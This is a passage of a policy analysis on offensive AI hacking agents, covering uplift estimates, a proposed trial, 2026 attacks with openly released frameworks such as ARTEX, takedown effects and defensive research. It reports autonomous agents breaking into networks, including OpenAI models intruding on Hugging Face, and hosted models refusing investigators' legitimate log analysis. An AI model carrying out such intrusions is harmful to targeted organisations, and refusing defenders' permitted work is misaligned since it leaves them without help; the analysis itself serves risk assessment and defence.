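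Attackers can also improve an agent after its release. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised an agent's score on the benchmark InterCode CTF by more than 40% with eight GPU-hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, and without outside help. The gain is relative, so a score of 40% would become more than 56%. Renting the chip for that long usually costs tens of dollars. A maker who tests an agent only once before publishing it therefore measures something close to the least it can do.

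Policies trained in abstract simulators probably add the least. The NASimJax results show that such policies can generalise to new networks within a simulator, but the main evidence that they work outside one is CybORG's small test on three machines. These policies mainly learn which action to take next, and a language model can already work that out from the output of ordinary tools.

### Defenders, novices and other tools

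None of these tests had a security team that was trying to stop the attack. Zero Energy had no people watching it. At the university, the IT staff knew about the study and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Speed matters much more when somebody is watching. Suppose that a security team has a 5% chance in each hour of noticing an intruder and removing them. The chance of remaining undetected for t hours is then

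0.95ᵗ

which is 45% for GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy and 11% for GPT-6 Astra's. Without defenders the two models look equally successful, but with this security team one would succeed four times as often as the other. The 5% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for an AI intruder. It could be higher, because agents make many failed attempts, or lower if an agent knows how to keep quiet.

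There is also little evidence on which attackers benefit most. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), which draws on data from a hacking competition where people used language models, calls it unclear how much such help improves performance on security tasks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a penetration-testing novice who practised with an AI agent, and compared the results with those of entrants in a national competition. It reports that the agent made it easier to start by structuring the work, but a comparison with other people's scores cannot show how the novice would have done without the agent. The finding may also not apply to criminals, who, unlike students trying to learn, may be happy to let the agent do everything.

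*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) uses a better design for a similar problem in biology. It compares novices who had language models with novices who did not, with experts, and with the models alone. If a model does as well alone as it does with a novice, the novice contributes nothing, and a criminal's lack of skill is no protection. If the model does better alone, the novice is making the results worse.

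The live-network study shows how hard it is to compare a released agent fairly with attackers' alternatives. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS made six valid findings in ten hours and Codex made four, but Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and Lin and colleagues did not restart it. An attacker could have kept rerunning Codex for the rest of the ten hours. It might have found the same four flaws each time, in which case publishing ARTEMIS gave attackers two extra findings, or it might have overtaken ARTEMIS. Lin and colleagues' claim that the release added very little risk depends partly on which of these is true.

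Attackers can also hire a skilled person, buy stolen passwords or use free tools such as Metasploit. A thief with a working password may not need to find a flaw. These options reduce how much an agent adds to an attacker's ability, but more for some attackers than for others. A criminal group that already employs good hackers loses little if a laboratory withholds its framework, while somebody with no money or contacts may have no substitute.

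### An experiment that would settle the question

A randomised trial could measure uplift directly. Researchers would recruit two kinds of people, working penetration testers and novices who are comfortable with computers but have no training in security. They would then assign members of each group at random to one of four sets of tools:

1. Free testing tools and a search engine.
2. The same, plus an open-weight model in a plain coding agent.
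3. The same model in the framework under study.
4. The same model and framework, after training in the environment under study.

Every participant would have the same time and budget. The second group's success rate minus the first's gives the uplift from the model. The third's minus the second's gives the uplift from the framework, and the fourth's minus the third's gives the uplift from training. The researchers would also run each agent without a person, as the biologists did.

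The targets should be several emulated company networks built by different teams, so that the result does not depend on one network's peculiarities. Each network needs simulated staff doing ordinary work and a professional security team that does not know when an attack will come. An attack counts as a success only if it reaches its goal before the defenders stop it. The researchers should record the money and hours each success took, since attacks that take less money or time can add to the risk even if the success rate stays the same.

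Withholding the framework from novices would achieve nothing if they did no better with it than with the plain agent, and worked no faster and spent no less. If they did much better with it, there would be a strong case for vetted access, even if the professionals gained nothing.

The trial would have to be large. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40% takes about 80 people per group, by the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm). Testing four sets of tools at two levels of skill would require eight groups, or 640 people. At the $2,000 per person that Lin and colleagues paid, fees would total $1.28 million. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25%, similar to what frameworks added on the web applications, would take about 1,100 people per group and cost nearly $18 million. Researchers could reduce these numbers by having each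 person attack several networks with different tools in random order, although people would learn from one attack to the next.

The answer would also go out of date as models improved. A better model may no longer need the framework's help with planning, or may be the first able to make full use of the framework. The researchers would therefore have to keep the networks secret and repeat at least the comparison between the second and third sets of tools whenever a much stronger open-weight model appeared.

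## What attackers did with openly released agents in 2026, and whether withdrawal worked

Nobody has run this trial, but attackers have used openly released frameworks against real organisations, and the owners of two frameworks have tried to withdraw them. These incidents are weaker evidence than a trial because they have no comparison group and most victims stay anonymous, although they do involve real criminals and working security teams.

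### ARTEX

On 26 July 2026, a Chinese security engineer who publishes as Autumn-27 posted ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub. ARTEX is unrelated to the research agent ARTEMIS, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one and describes a goal in ordinary language. A group of agents then pursues that goal.

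Attackers were using ARTEX by August, at most five weeks after its release. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, lists targets in ten sectors, including finance, government, healthcare, energy and law. Most of the attackers' copies ran on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which showed no noticeable safeguards when used this way.

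The clearest harm was in South Korea, where attackers looking for money stole personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Japanese financial institutions were also victims, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). Greig also reports that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for an ARTEX attack on ConnectWise, a company whose software other firms use to manage and back up their computers.

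In one version of its alert, the FBI says the ConnectWise attack "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customers' systems. The version reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) on 19 November mentions only attempted sign-ins at those customers, as does YAC News's description of the alert. Attempted sign-ins may have failed, so the attackers could have entered the systems of anywhere from a few of those customers to all of them.

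Amazon published its own findings on the day of the FBI's alert. It had seen several separate groups with links to China using ARTEX, according to Greig. One operation stole the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, then used them to run agents that searched for more keys. Another targeted cryptocurrency exchanges.

| Case | Number | What the number counts | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
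| South Korean financial institutions | About 67,000 | People whose information the attackers took | FBI, relying on CrowdStrike, Zscaler and CERT-EU |
| ConnectWise's backup customers | More than 2,250 | Customers with at least attempted sign-ins | FBI, relying on Microsoft |
| October campaign by a group called Vapor Panda | More than 200 | Organisations that the group targeted | CrowdStrike |
| Switzerland | 5 | Confirmed attacks involving AI agents | Swiss National Cyber Security Centre |

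The last two rows come from ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of security news. The four numbers count different things, so their sum would be meaningless. The Swiss number covers AI agents in general, so some of the five attacks may not have involved ARTEX.

The FBI says some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, the figure that news reports repeated most often. YAC News traces this figure to Microsoft. The figure covers only the fast cases, so it doesn't show how long a typical ARTEX intrusion takes or how many fail.

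### CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and Cairn

The best account of CyberStrikeAI in use comes from the Russian security company Kaspersky. In November its researchers described a campaign against schools and other educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The attackers brought in CyberStrikeAI after breaking into a network, then took full control of the network. Human attackers or other tools may therefore have carried out the initial break-in.

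Much less is public about PentAGI and Cairn. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists both among the frameworks it has seen attackers use, and the Italian and Swiss agencies mention them in their warnings. But CISA does not say which frameworks were used in which incidents, so its alert doesn't show how many intrusions involved either one.

ARTEX and Cairn are separate projects, but their designs are also connected. ARTEX's documentation cites Cairn as a reference, according to YAC News. Critics of open publication worried that public tools would build on one another, and this has also happened outside universities, where one public framework helped its successor's author and attackers then adopted both.

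### How much the agencies know

Google published the first of these warnings, *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), on 30 October. It describes recent intrusions as highly automated and advises organisations on repairing the damage. Staff at Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, co-wrote it, and they see evidence first-hand because they investigate break-ins for the victims.

Google's threat intelligence group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 16 November. Google had found Russian-speaking hackers using a system called exploit_agent for what it considers the first fully automated cyberattack, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). Google can only judge this from the attacks it has found, so there may have been earlier ones.

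The Italian and Swiss agencies warned about automated attacks in late November. The Swiss centre added that the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October. This measures how many people were running such agents, including some defenders.

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) followed on 30 November, after the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's direct involvement is strong evidence that the attacks happened, though it gives little indication of how common they were. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

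On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) widened the bureau's warning from ARTEX to the whole class of tools. ("Super intelligence" is the American government's current term for AI in general.) The FBI said campaigns had been hitting government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October. Constantin (2026) noted in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the notice names no victims. Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not announce any arrests or say which groups were responsible.

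These warnings are not fully independent. The FBI took most of its case details from companies, and CISA's alert refers readers to the FBI, Google and Microsoft. So several agencies may be describing the same few campaigns.

The timing of the FBI's first alert also encouraged people to blame ARTEX for too much. It came out during a run of failures at Microsoft, American airports and large banks. Stanton's *What is ARTEX?* (2026) reports that no evidence has linked those outages to ARTEX, and officials have traced several of them to technical faults.

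### Faster attacks or more capable attackers?

CISA says the frameworks let attackers work faster, try more approaches and reach more organisations, but do not change the methods attackers use or the flaws they target. Familiar defences, such as installing updates promptly and strengthening sign-in checks, therefore still work. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany also describe familiar attacks that move faster.

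Italy's incident response team, CSIRT Italia, says in a statement quoted by The Hacker News that the agents combine minor weaknesses into complex attacks and adapt as they go. It says this lets attackers, "even those with little structure", operate at a level that normally requires skilled people and ample resources. The FBI also says that people with minimal technical expertise can now run complex operations against several targets at once.

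The two claims are compatible because CISA is describing attack techniques and CSIRT Italia is describing who can use them. An agent that introduces no new techniques can still let people without a skilled attacker's training carry out attacks.

Anthropic's data help to explain the difference. The company compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and every one fitted an existing category. But the catalogue had no categories for an agent running a whole attack or deciding by itself what to do next, and these behaviours set the most dangerous attackers apart. An investigator who sorts an AI attack by method will therefore find nothing new, even if the attacker could never have carried it out without AI.

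It is harder to establish whether less skilled attackers have gained so much. Most of the attackers that companies have described in detail look experienced. Microsoft attributes the ConnectWise attack to a state-backed group, and CrowdStrike tracks the group it calls Vapor Panda. This fits CISA's account better. However, companies can most easily identify groups they already know, and a beginner who uses ARTEX once will usually not appear in any report.

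Amazon takes a position between the two, saying that automation lets small groups run several campaigns at once on a scale they could not manage before. Such a group may already know how to break into a network and lack only the staff to break into twenty. Amazon's explanation is probably the one best supported by the incidents so far. The FBI and CSIRT Italia may well be right about beginners, but neither has published a case of a beginner succeeding.

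People still choose the targets and supervise the work, according to ThreatRoundup. The agents are also conspicuous. The FBI says ARTEX generates a lot of traffic that may set off alarms, and Google says the automated tools it studied trade stealth for speed.

An attacker can benefit from working faster even if it raises the hourly risk of discovery. A careful human intruder who needs 40 hours and has a 5% chance of being discovered each hour has a 0.95⁴⁰ chance of finishing undiscovered, or about 13%. An agent that needs only three hours has a 0.8³ chance, or about 51%, even with an hourly risk of 20%. These rates are invented, but they show why defenders can't rely on noise alone to catch an agent in time. The FBI now recommends that organisations automate their first response, such as isolating a system, and have staff review it afterwards.

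### The share that open release explains

Attackers who used ARTEX might have managed without it. If A is the number of successful attacks with openly released frameworks, and A₀ is the number that the same people would have completed with other tools, then the share due to open release is

(A − A₀) / A

If 100 attacks succeed (A) and 70 of them would have happened anyway (A₀), the share is 30%. Investigators can in principle count A, but nobody can observe A₀ directly.

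Some attackers clearly had alternatives. In the second quarter of 2026, before ARTEX was public, an attacker got into an organisation's cloud systems and combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of instructions for agents. CyberInsider, reporting on Google's research, says the attacker took under six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal passwords and keys. The exploit_agent system that Google described in November is also not among the frameworks CISA names. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, now assumes every attacker uses AI in some way.

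If one person can put together a working system in an afternoon, a free framework saves a capable attacker perhaps a day or two of work. State-backed groups could easily do that work themselves. Their use of ARTEX shows that it was convenient, and perhaps that they wanted to look like everybody else, but it is little evidence that they needed it.

Open release probably explains a larger share of attacks by small groups than of attacks by governments. Someone who can follow installation instructions may be unable to design a group of cooperating agents, even with a chatbot's help. The laboratory comparisons also suggest that frameworks matter most on long intrusions, which beginners find hardest.

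Counting incidents also makes the open frameworks look more important than they are. Researchers can recognise ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which users control the agents, because every version uses the same icon. Private tools are rarely so easy to identify, so an investigator may see a fast, automated attack without knowing which tool produced it.

The answer also depends on whether the question is about one release or the general practice of releasing frameworks. Suppose a group cannot build its own framework but can choose among five equally good public ones. Withdrawing one would prevent none of the group's attacks, because it would switch to another, while withdrawing all five would prevent every attack. Each author could then truthfully say that their own release made no difference, even though the attacks depended on at least one framework being public. CISA names five frameworks,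 and they are probably close enough substitutes for this to matter.

ARTEX cannot work without a model, and its users have mostly relied on cheap models that did not refuse their requests or on stolen access. If the only capable models had been hosted ones with good safeguards, the same framework might have done much less harm. Some of the damage that seems to result from publishing a framework is therefore due to the availability of permissive models to use with it.

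### What survived the withdrawals

On 8 October, Autumn-27 took ARTEX off GitHub after it had been public for 74 days. In a statement, the developer denied any connection with the attacks, said the tool was for learning, research and authorised testing, and announced that it would become closed source and receive no more updates.

An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November users had made more than 6,900 forks, which are complete copies of the project in their own accounts, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). It also had nearly 18,500 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. The original had collected perhaps 2,000 stars in its first ten weeks.

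The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 versions built from the code and sorted them into 11 families, some with new names. There is also a paid edition, ARTEX PRO. Neither the FBI nor Google has named its seller.

Somebody added a hidden backdoor to at least one ready-to-run package of ARTEX, which gave outsiders control of any computer that ran it. People downloaded the package about 9,000 times. Between 2 and 4 November, 62 ARTEX installations on the open internet were running it, according to a Cloud Security Alliance research note that YAC News describes. The alliance found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor. Such copies endanger penetration testers as well as criminals, since a tester's computer may hold several clients' passwords and details of their unrepaired flaws. When the author removes the original, honest users lose the version they had most reason to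 trust.

The security company Intezer made the most detailed count of ARTEX's spread, which The Hacker News published on 4 December. Between 1 June and 24 November, Intezer found 8,427 ARTEX consoles that anyone could reach over the internet, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after 8 October. About 4,200 consoles were online in the last week of the count.

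The Hacker News wrote that the withdrawal was supposed to slow ARTEX down and "the opposite happened". The count shows that ARTEX kept spreading, but use was already climbing steeply, so the count doesn't show that the withdrawal caused the increase, or even that it had no effect. The researchers found 831 consoles from before the withdrawal. Fewer than 10 a week appeared in August, so nearly all of the 831 must have appeared between the start of September and 8 October, at roughly 140 a week. The weekly number had therefore risen more than tenfold before the author withdrew ARTEX. Another tenfold rise would have brought it to about 1,400, slightly more than the researchers saw.

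The withdrawal also coincided with publicity about the tool. Security companies had just connected ARTEX with state-backed attacks, and newspapers and governments then warned about it by name for two months. Many people who had never heard of it will have gone looking for it, including researchers who wanted to study it.

The translation explains only part of the growth. Of the consoles whose language the researchers could identify, 80% were in Chinese and 19% in English. If those shares hold for all the consoles, about 1,600 were in English. Even if all of those appeared after 8 October, about 6,000 of the later consoles were in other languages, mostly Chinese.

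The number of consoles is also an imperfect measure of the number of attackers. The researchers counted internet addresses, so a user who moved to a new server was counted twice. Half of the consoles disappeared within about eight days, which suggests that many users were changing servers or experimenting briefly. Many consoles belonged to researchers and authorised testers. But the FBI expects that many more installations are hidden behind firewalls.

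*ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports that another company, Censys, found 1,465 computers running exposed copies in early November. At least a tenth of them also had other malicious tools, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. That is a rough lower limit on the share run by attackers, though penetration testers use many of the same tools.

ThreatBook, a Chinese security firm, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September. At the end of November, ThreatBook said it was discontinuing the open version because attackers had abused it, and removed the project from GitHub. By then users had made more than 1,300 forks. Independent copies remained available, and ThreatBook could only advise people not to assume they were safe. The project's front page had told users to test only systems they owned or had permission to test, but this evidently did not stop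 the attackers.

Neither withdrawal removed the tool from circulation. At most, each ended the official updates and made the code a little harder to find. Volunteers have kept updating ARTEX, and even an old copy works better when it runs on a better model.

### What code-hosting platforms may remove

An author has little power over other people's copies. When the owner of a public GitHub project deletes it, the forks stay online. ARTEX's licence, the AGPL-3.0, also lets anyone copy, change and republish the code, and the author cannot revoke that permission for anyone who follows its terms. A copyright complaint, the usual way to get code removed from a website, would therefore probably fail against a fork that follows the licence. It might succeed against someone who sold a modified version without sharing the source code.

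GitHub itself could act, under rules that grew out of a dispute in March 2021. Several groups of hackers were already exploiting flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, when Microsoft released urgent fixes. About a week later, a security researcher posted a demonstration exploit for the flaws on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub removed it within hours because attackers were actively using the flaws.

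The removal angered many researchers, who pointed out that patches were available and that GitHub hosted exploits for many other companies' products. Some suspected that Microsoft was protecting its own products. Other researchers supported the removal because tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched and a ready-made exploit would help more criminals attack them.

GitHub proposed new rules in April 2021, asked for comments, and adopted a revised version in June. The rules explicitly allow dual-use security tools and research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. They forbid people to use GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks that do technical damage, for example by delivering malware from its servers. If people abuse a dual-use project very widely, GitHub may restrict the specific copy involved to disrupt an attack in progress that relies on GitHub for delivery. It normally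 requires visitors to log in, and removes the content only as a last resort. The owner can appeal.

The rules therefore depend much more on how an attacker uses GitHub than on how dangerous the code is. ARTEX runs on the attacker's own server, so a criminal who downloads it from GitHub and later uses it to rob a bank is not using GitHub during the robbery. On a natural reading, the rules give GitHub no clear ground for removing a faithful copy of ARTEX, however many people misuse it elsewhere.

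GitHub still had these rules in 2025, and its actions in late 2026 are consistent with them. ARTEX's author and ThreatBook removed their own projects. The English translation was still on GitHub on 24 November, eleven days after the FBI warned that forks were keeping the tool available to attackers.

GitHub could change its rules to cover frameworks that attackers use widely. It could then disable thousands of forks at once, which no author can do. Criminals who already had the code would keep it, and others would upload it elsewhere under new names. But removal would hinder people who find a tool through GitHub's search page and install it in ten minutes. If CSIRT Italia is right, they gain the most from a framework. It would be difficult to write a rule that covers ARTEX but not Metasploit, which criminals have also used for many years.

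### Data that would show whether withdrawal reduces attacks

The number of successful intrusions matters more than the number of consoles, which is easy to count. CISA, Mandiant and the large security companies could publish monthly totals of intrusions for each framework without naming victims. They would need to say how they recognised the framework and date each intrusion by when it happened, since investigators often discover intrusions months later.

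Attacks with every kind of AI agent have been rising, so simply comparing ARTEX attacks before and after the withdrawal would be misleading. It would be better to compare ARTEX with a framework that nobody has withdrawn. Suppose that monthly intrusions with ARTEX rose from 20 to 60 after October, while those with the other framework rose from 10 to 50. If ARTEX intrusions had also grown fivefold, they would have reached 100 a month. The withdrawal might therefore have prevented 40 intrusions a month, even though ARTEX intrusions tripled.

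The attackers might instead have switched to the other framework, in which case the withdrawal prevented no attacks. To test for this, the agencies would also have to publish the total number of automated attacks, including those where they could not identify the tool. If ARTEX's numbers fell behind while the total continued on its earlier trend, the attackers had changed tools.

CyberStrikeAI closed almost eight weeks after ARTEX and with less publicity, so comparing the two could help separate the effect of withdrawal from the effect of publicity. The figures for the months before December would have to come from records that investigators already hold.

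It would also help to know when each attacker obtained the code. This is often hard to find out because the framework runs on the attacker's server and leaves no copy with the victim, but investigators have examined some of those servers. If most attackers since October used copies obtained before the withdrawal, only an earlier withdrawal, or no release at all, could have stopped them. If most downloaded a fork later, GitHub could have made a difference by removing the forks.

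## What defenders gain from openness and lose from restriction

Supporters of open publication accept that criminals will use some released tools, but argue that defenders gain at least as much from them. The attacks with ARTEX and similar frameworks show what attackers gained, but defenders' gains depend on whether they can run the tools and fix the flaws the tools find.

### Why automated defenders need automated attackers

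Much of the case for open training environments comes from research on autonomous cyber defence, in which programs respond to an intrusion by themselves, for example by isolating a machine or rebuilding it from a clean copy. Companies already automate some responses with fixed rules, but researchers want programs to learn when to use each one, mainly through reinforcement learning.

A defensive program that learns by practice needs thousands of intrusions to train on. No human hacker could stage that many, and no company would let a half-trained program practise on real ones, so the attacker has to be a program too.

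The choice of attacker also determines what the defender learns. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, trained defenders on a simulated network of 13 machines. One scripted attacker headed straight for a critical server, while the other tried to take over the whole network on the way. The scores are penalties, so zero is perfect:

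| Defender trained against | Score against the direct attacker | Score against the wandering attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacker | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Wandering attacker | −79.0 | −61.0 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 |

The defender trained only against the direct attacker lost more than five times as many points to the other attacker. Training against both made the defender less fragile, but it did worse against each attacker than the defender trained only against that one. Real intruders also vary far more than two scripts do.

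McFadden and colleagues also reviewed 66 papers and found that 34.9% did not account for changing conditions. The most common failure was assuming that other actors, such as the attacker, always behave the same way. Hicks and colleagues recommend using attackers that adapt and, where possible, training attackers and defenders against each other.

Better defenders may therefore require better attackers, which somebody could misuse. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute raised this problem in a 2023 report, asking how far anyone can build defensive agents without offensive ones. They recommended tight controls on the spread of the agents and the know-how, and looking for ways to limit the attackers' abilities without weakening the defenders.

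### What the CAGE challenges revealed

The best-known shared environment for this research is CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation), a series of open competitions built on the Australian simulator CybORG. Teams submit defending agents, and the organisers score them against scripted attackers. The second challenge used three attackers, according to *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025). Each turn, defenders lost points for every machine the attacker fully controlled, and they lost more for more valuable machines. In the fourth challenge, a team of defenders protected a company-style network for 500 turns while simulated staff tried to work.

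*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) tested four defenders built for the fourth challenge, training a stronger attacker separately against each one. A small language model proposed attack strategies, a second model turned them into programs for the simulator, and the first model was trained on the results. The defenders' losses were on average 628% higher than against the standard script. An attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a language model, raised them by only 36%.

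Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, exposed the same weakness without a trained attacker. They adjusted the standard script by hand so that it took over machines faster and did more damage once in control. The two leading public defenders, KEEP and H-MARL, then lost about six times as many points as before. H-MARL lost about 843 points to the adjusted script and 850 to the trained attacker of Masukawa and colleagues. Researchers could have found this weakness much earlier, but according to Masukawa and colleagues, they had tested such defenders "almost exclusively" against fixed scripts.

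Rice and colleagues were also able to find problems with the scoring because the simulator and both defenders were public. The simulator deducts a point for every order to rebuild a machine, including orders it discards because the defender is still busy. The published scoring tables omit this charge, which accounts for about 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL. Two runs of an identical defender can also differ by chance by up to 14.9 points, about three times the gap between first and second place in the official ranking.

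Outsiders improved the second challenge in a similar way. According to Hicks and colleagues, other researchers found faults in it and published a corrected version and the faster simulator that McFadden and colleagues used. Another group tried to extend the challenge, ran into six problems and built a new environment, Cyberwheel.

All this is good evidence that open environments improve research, but not yet that they protect anyone, because Rice and colleagues know of no automated defender in production that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. The British defence laboratory Dstl had some success moving an agent from a simulator to a real system, but the engineering was difficult.

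These studies also did not need an agent that could attack real machines. The attackers in *Trident* can take only the actions the simulators allow. But Masukawa and colleagues warn that the risk of misuse will grow as simulators become more like real networks.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested automated defence on real software in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems had to find flaws in widely used open-source programs, prove each flaw with an input that triggered it, and write a patch. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help.

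The challenge was also an experiment in open release. Wheeler (2024) pointed out in *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)* that the rules included an open-source requirement, and DARPA has confirmed that all seven finalists' systems are now public.

The organisers had planted 63 flaws in copies of the programs. The systems found 54 and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real flaws nobody had planted. DARPA first announced 18 of these, and *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* explains that a security firm eventually reproduced 27 issues, though some did not matter for security.

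DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. The organisers' slides, in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, define this as the cost per success. Successes included assessing someone else's bug report as well as proving or patching a flaw, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The slides also report $359,000 in total spending and patches for 43 planted and 11 real flaws, or about $6,600 per patched flaw. One system working alone would probably cost less, because much of that money paid for several teams to work on the same flaws.

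All seven systems were published, but in March 2026 *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported that they were still "largely unusable outside their original teams". The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 cloud machines and depended on a cloud environment that closed after the final. Four teams had offered some way to run their systems locally. Chin and colleagues built a common framework, also called OSS-CRS, that runs such systems without the old environment. After moving Atlantis to it, they found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them severe, in eight projects.

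*From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) adopted the framework in April. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by then the finalists, competing for follow-up prizes, had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take part, and Theori, the third-placed team, had agreements with fewer than five of them.

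The teams that built the systems found most of these flaws, and could have done so without publishing them. The results are therefore stronger evidence for automated defence than for open release. OSS-CRS is the clearest gain from openness, because Chin and colleagues designed it after studying all seven teams' code.

People set up thousands of ARTEX consoles within four months of its release, whereas outsiders still could not easily run the DARPA systems after more than half a year. The DARPA systems probably spread more slowly partly because defence takes more work. An attacker can point a tool at a target and see what happens, but a defender has to connect the tool to a project's build process, then check and install the patches.

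Defenders who use open code can still depend on closed models. Zhang and colleagues report that only one finalist deployed an open-source model it had adapted, and that the competition gave teams little reason to use such models. If the company behind a hosted model blocks security work, a public system that relies on the model may stop working.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The model-hosting company Hugging Face ran into such a block during an attack on its systems. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and spread over a weekend. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, and did not know which AI model the agent system used.

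Five days later, OpenAI identified the models as its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report on the incident and OpenAI had promised a fuller account of its own, Fortune (2026) reported.

Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried hosted models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The log was full of attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face says this let the team do in hours what would usually take days.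 Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

The incident shows that defenders who depend entirely on hosted models can lose access when they most need help. OpenAI had never published the weights of the models responsible, so keeping weights private did not prevent the attack.

It is weaker evidence for publishing offensive agents, because the investigators needed a general model that would read attack logs, not a tool that breaks into networks. Vetted access might also have solved part of the problem, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes cover incident response. But a company has to get approval before an attack, and the provider's records would then include any working credentials in the logs the company submits.

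Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure. It adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its estimate of the time saved has no comparison group. Few victims have an AI company's hardware and staff, and a small hospital would probably have to rent computers and find a specialist in the middle of an attack.

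### Finding flaws and fixing them

Organisations are taking longer to repair known software flaws. The median time to patch one fully rose from 32 days to 43 in Verizon's annual study of security breaches, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The data cover November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted discovery. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws for the delays, and AI will probably increase that number further. Software flaws were the starting point of 31% of breaches, more than any other cause, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

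The systems from DARPA's challenge also find more than anyone fixes:

| Flaws | Found | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted for the final | 54 | 43 | 80% |
| Real, found during the final | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| Found later by the FuzzingBrain team | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Found later by Team Atlanta with OSS-CRS | 25 | 9 | 36% |

The first two rows count patches the systems wrote, and the last two, from Woeste, count repairs the projects made themselves. Some of the later repairs were still in progress, so those shares will probably rise.

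An automatic patch can also be wrong, which can be worse than having no patch if everyone believes the flaw is gone. Zhang and colleagues had a general coding agent, Claude Code, try to repair the planted flaws. Its patches for 53 of them passed every automatic check, but human reviewers found that 20 of those patches were faulty. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Diecks reports that 20 to 40% of a separate set of 630 AI-written patches were wrong.

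People therefore have to check the work, and many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after unconfirmed AI-written submissions overwhelmed the reviewers, according to Chin and colleagues. CIS's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of a HackerOne reward programme to a similar backlog. Publishing a tool that finds flaws can make defenders' work harder if its users submit reports without checking them or offering fixes.

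Slow repairs can give attackers the advantage even when both sides use the same tool. If attackers learn of a flaw on the day its maker announces it, an organisation is exposed for

time to patch − time to attack

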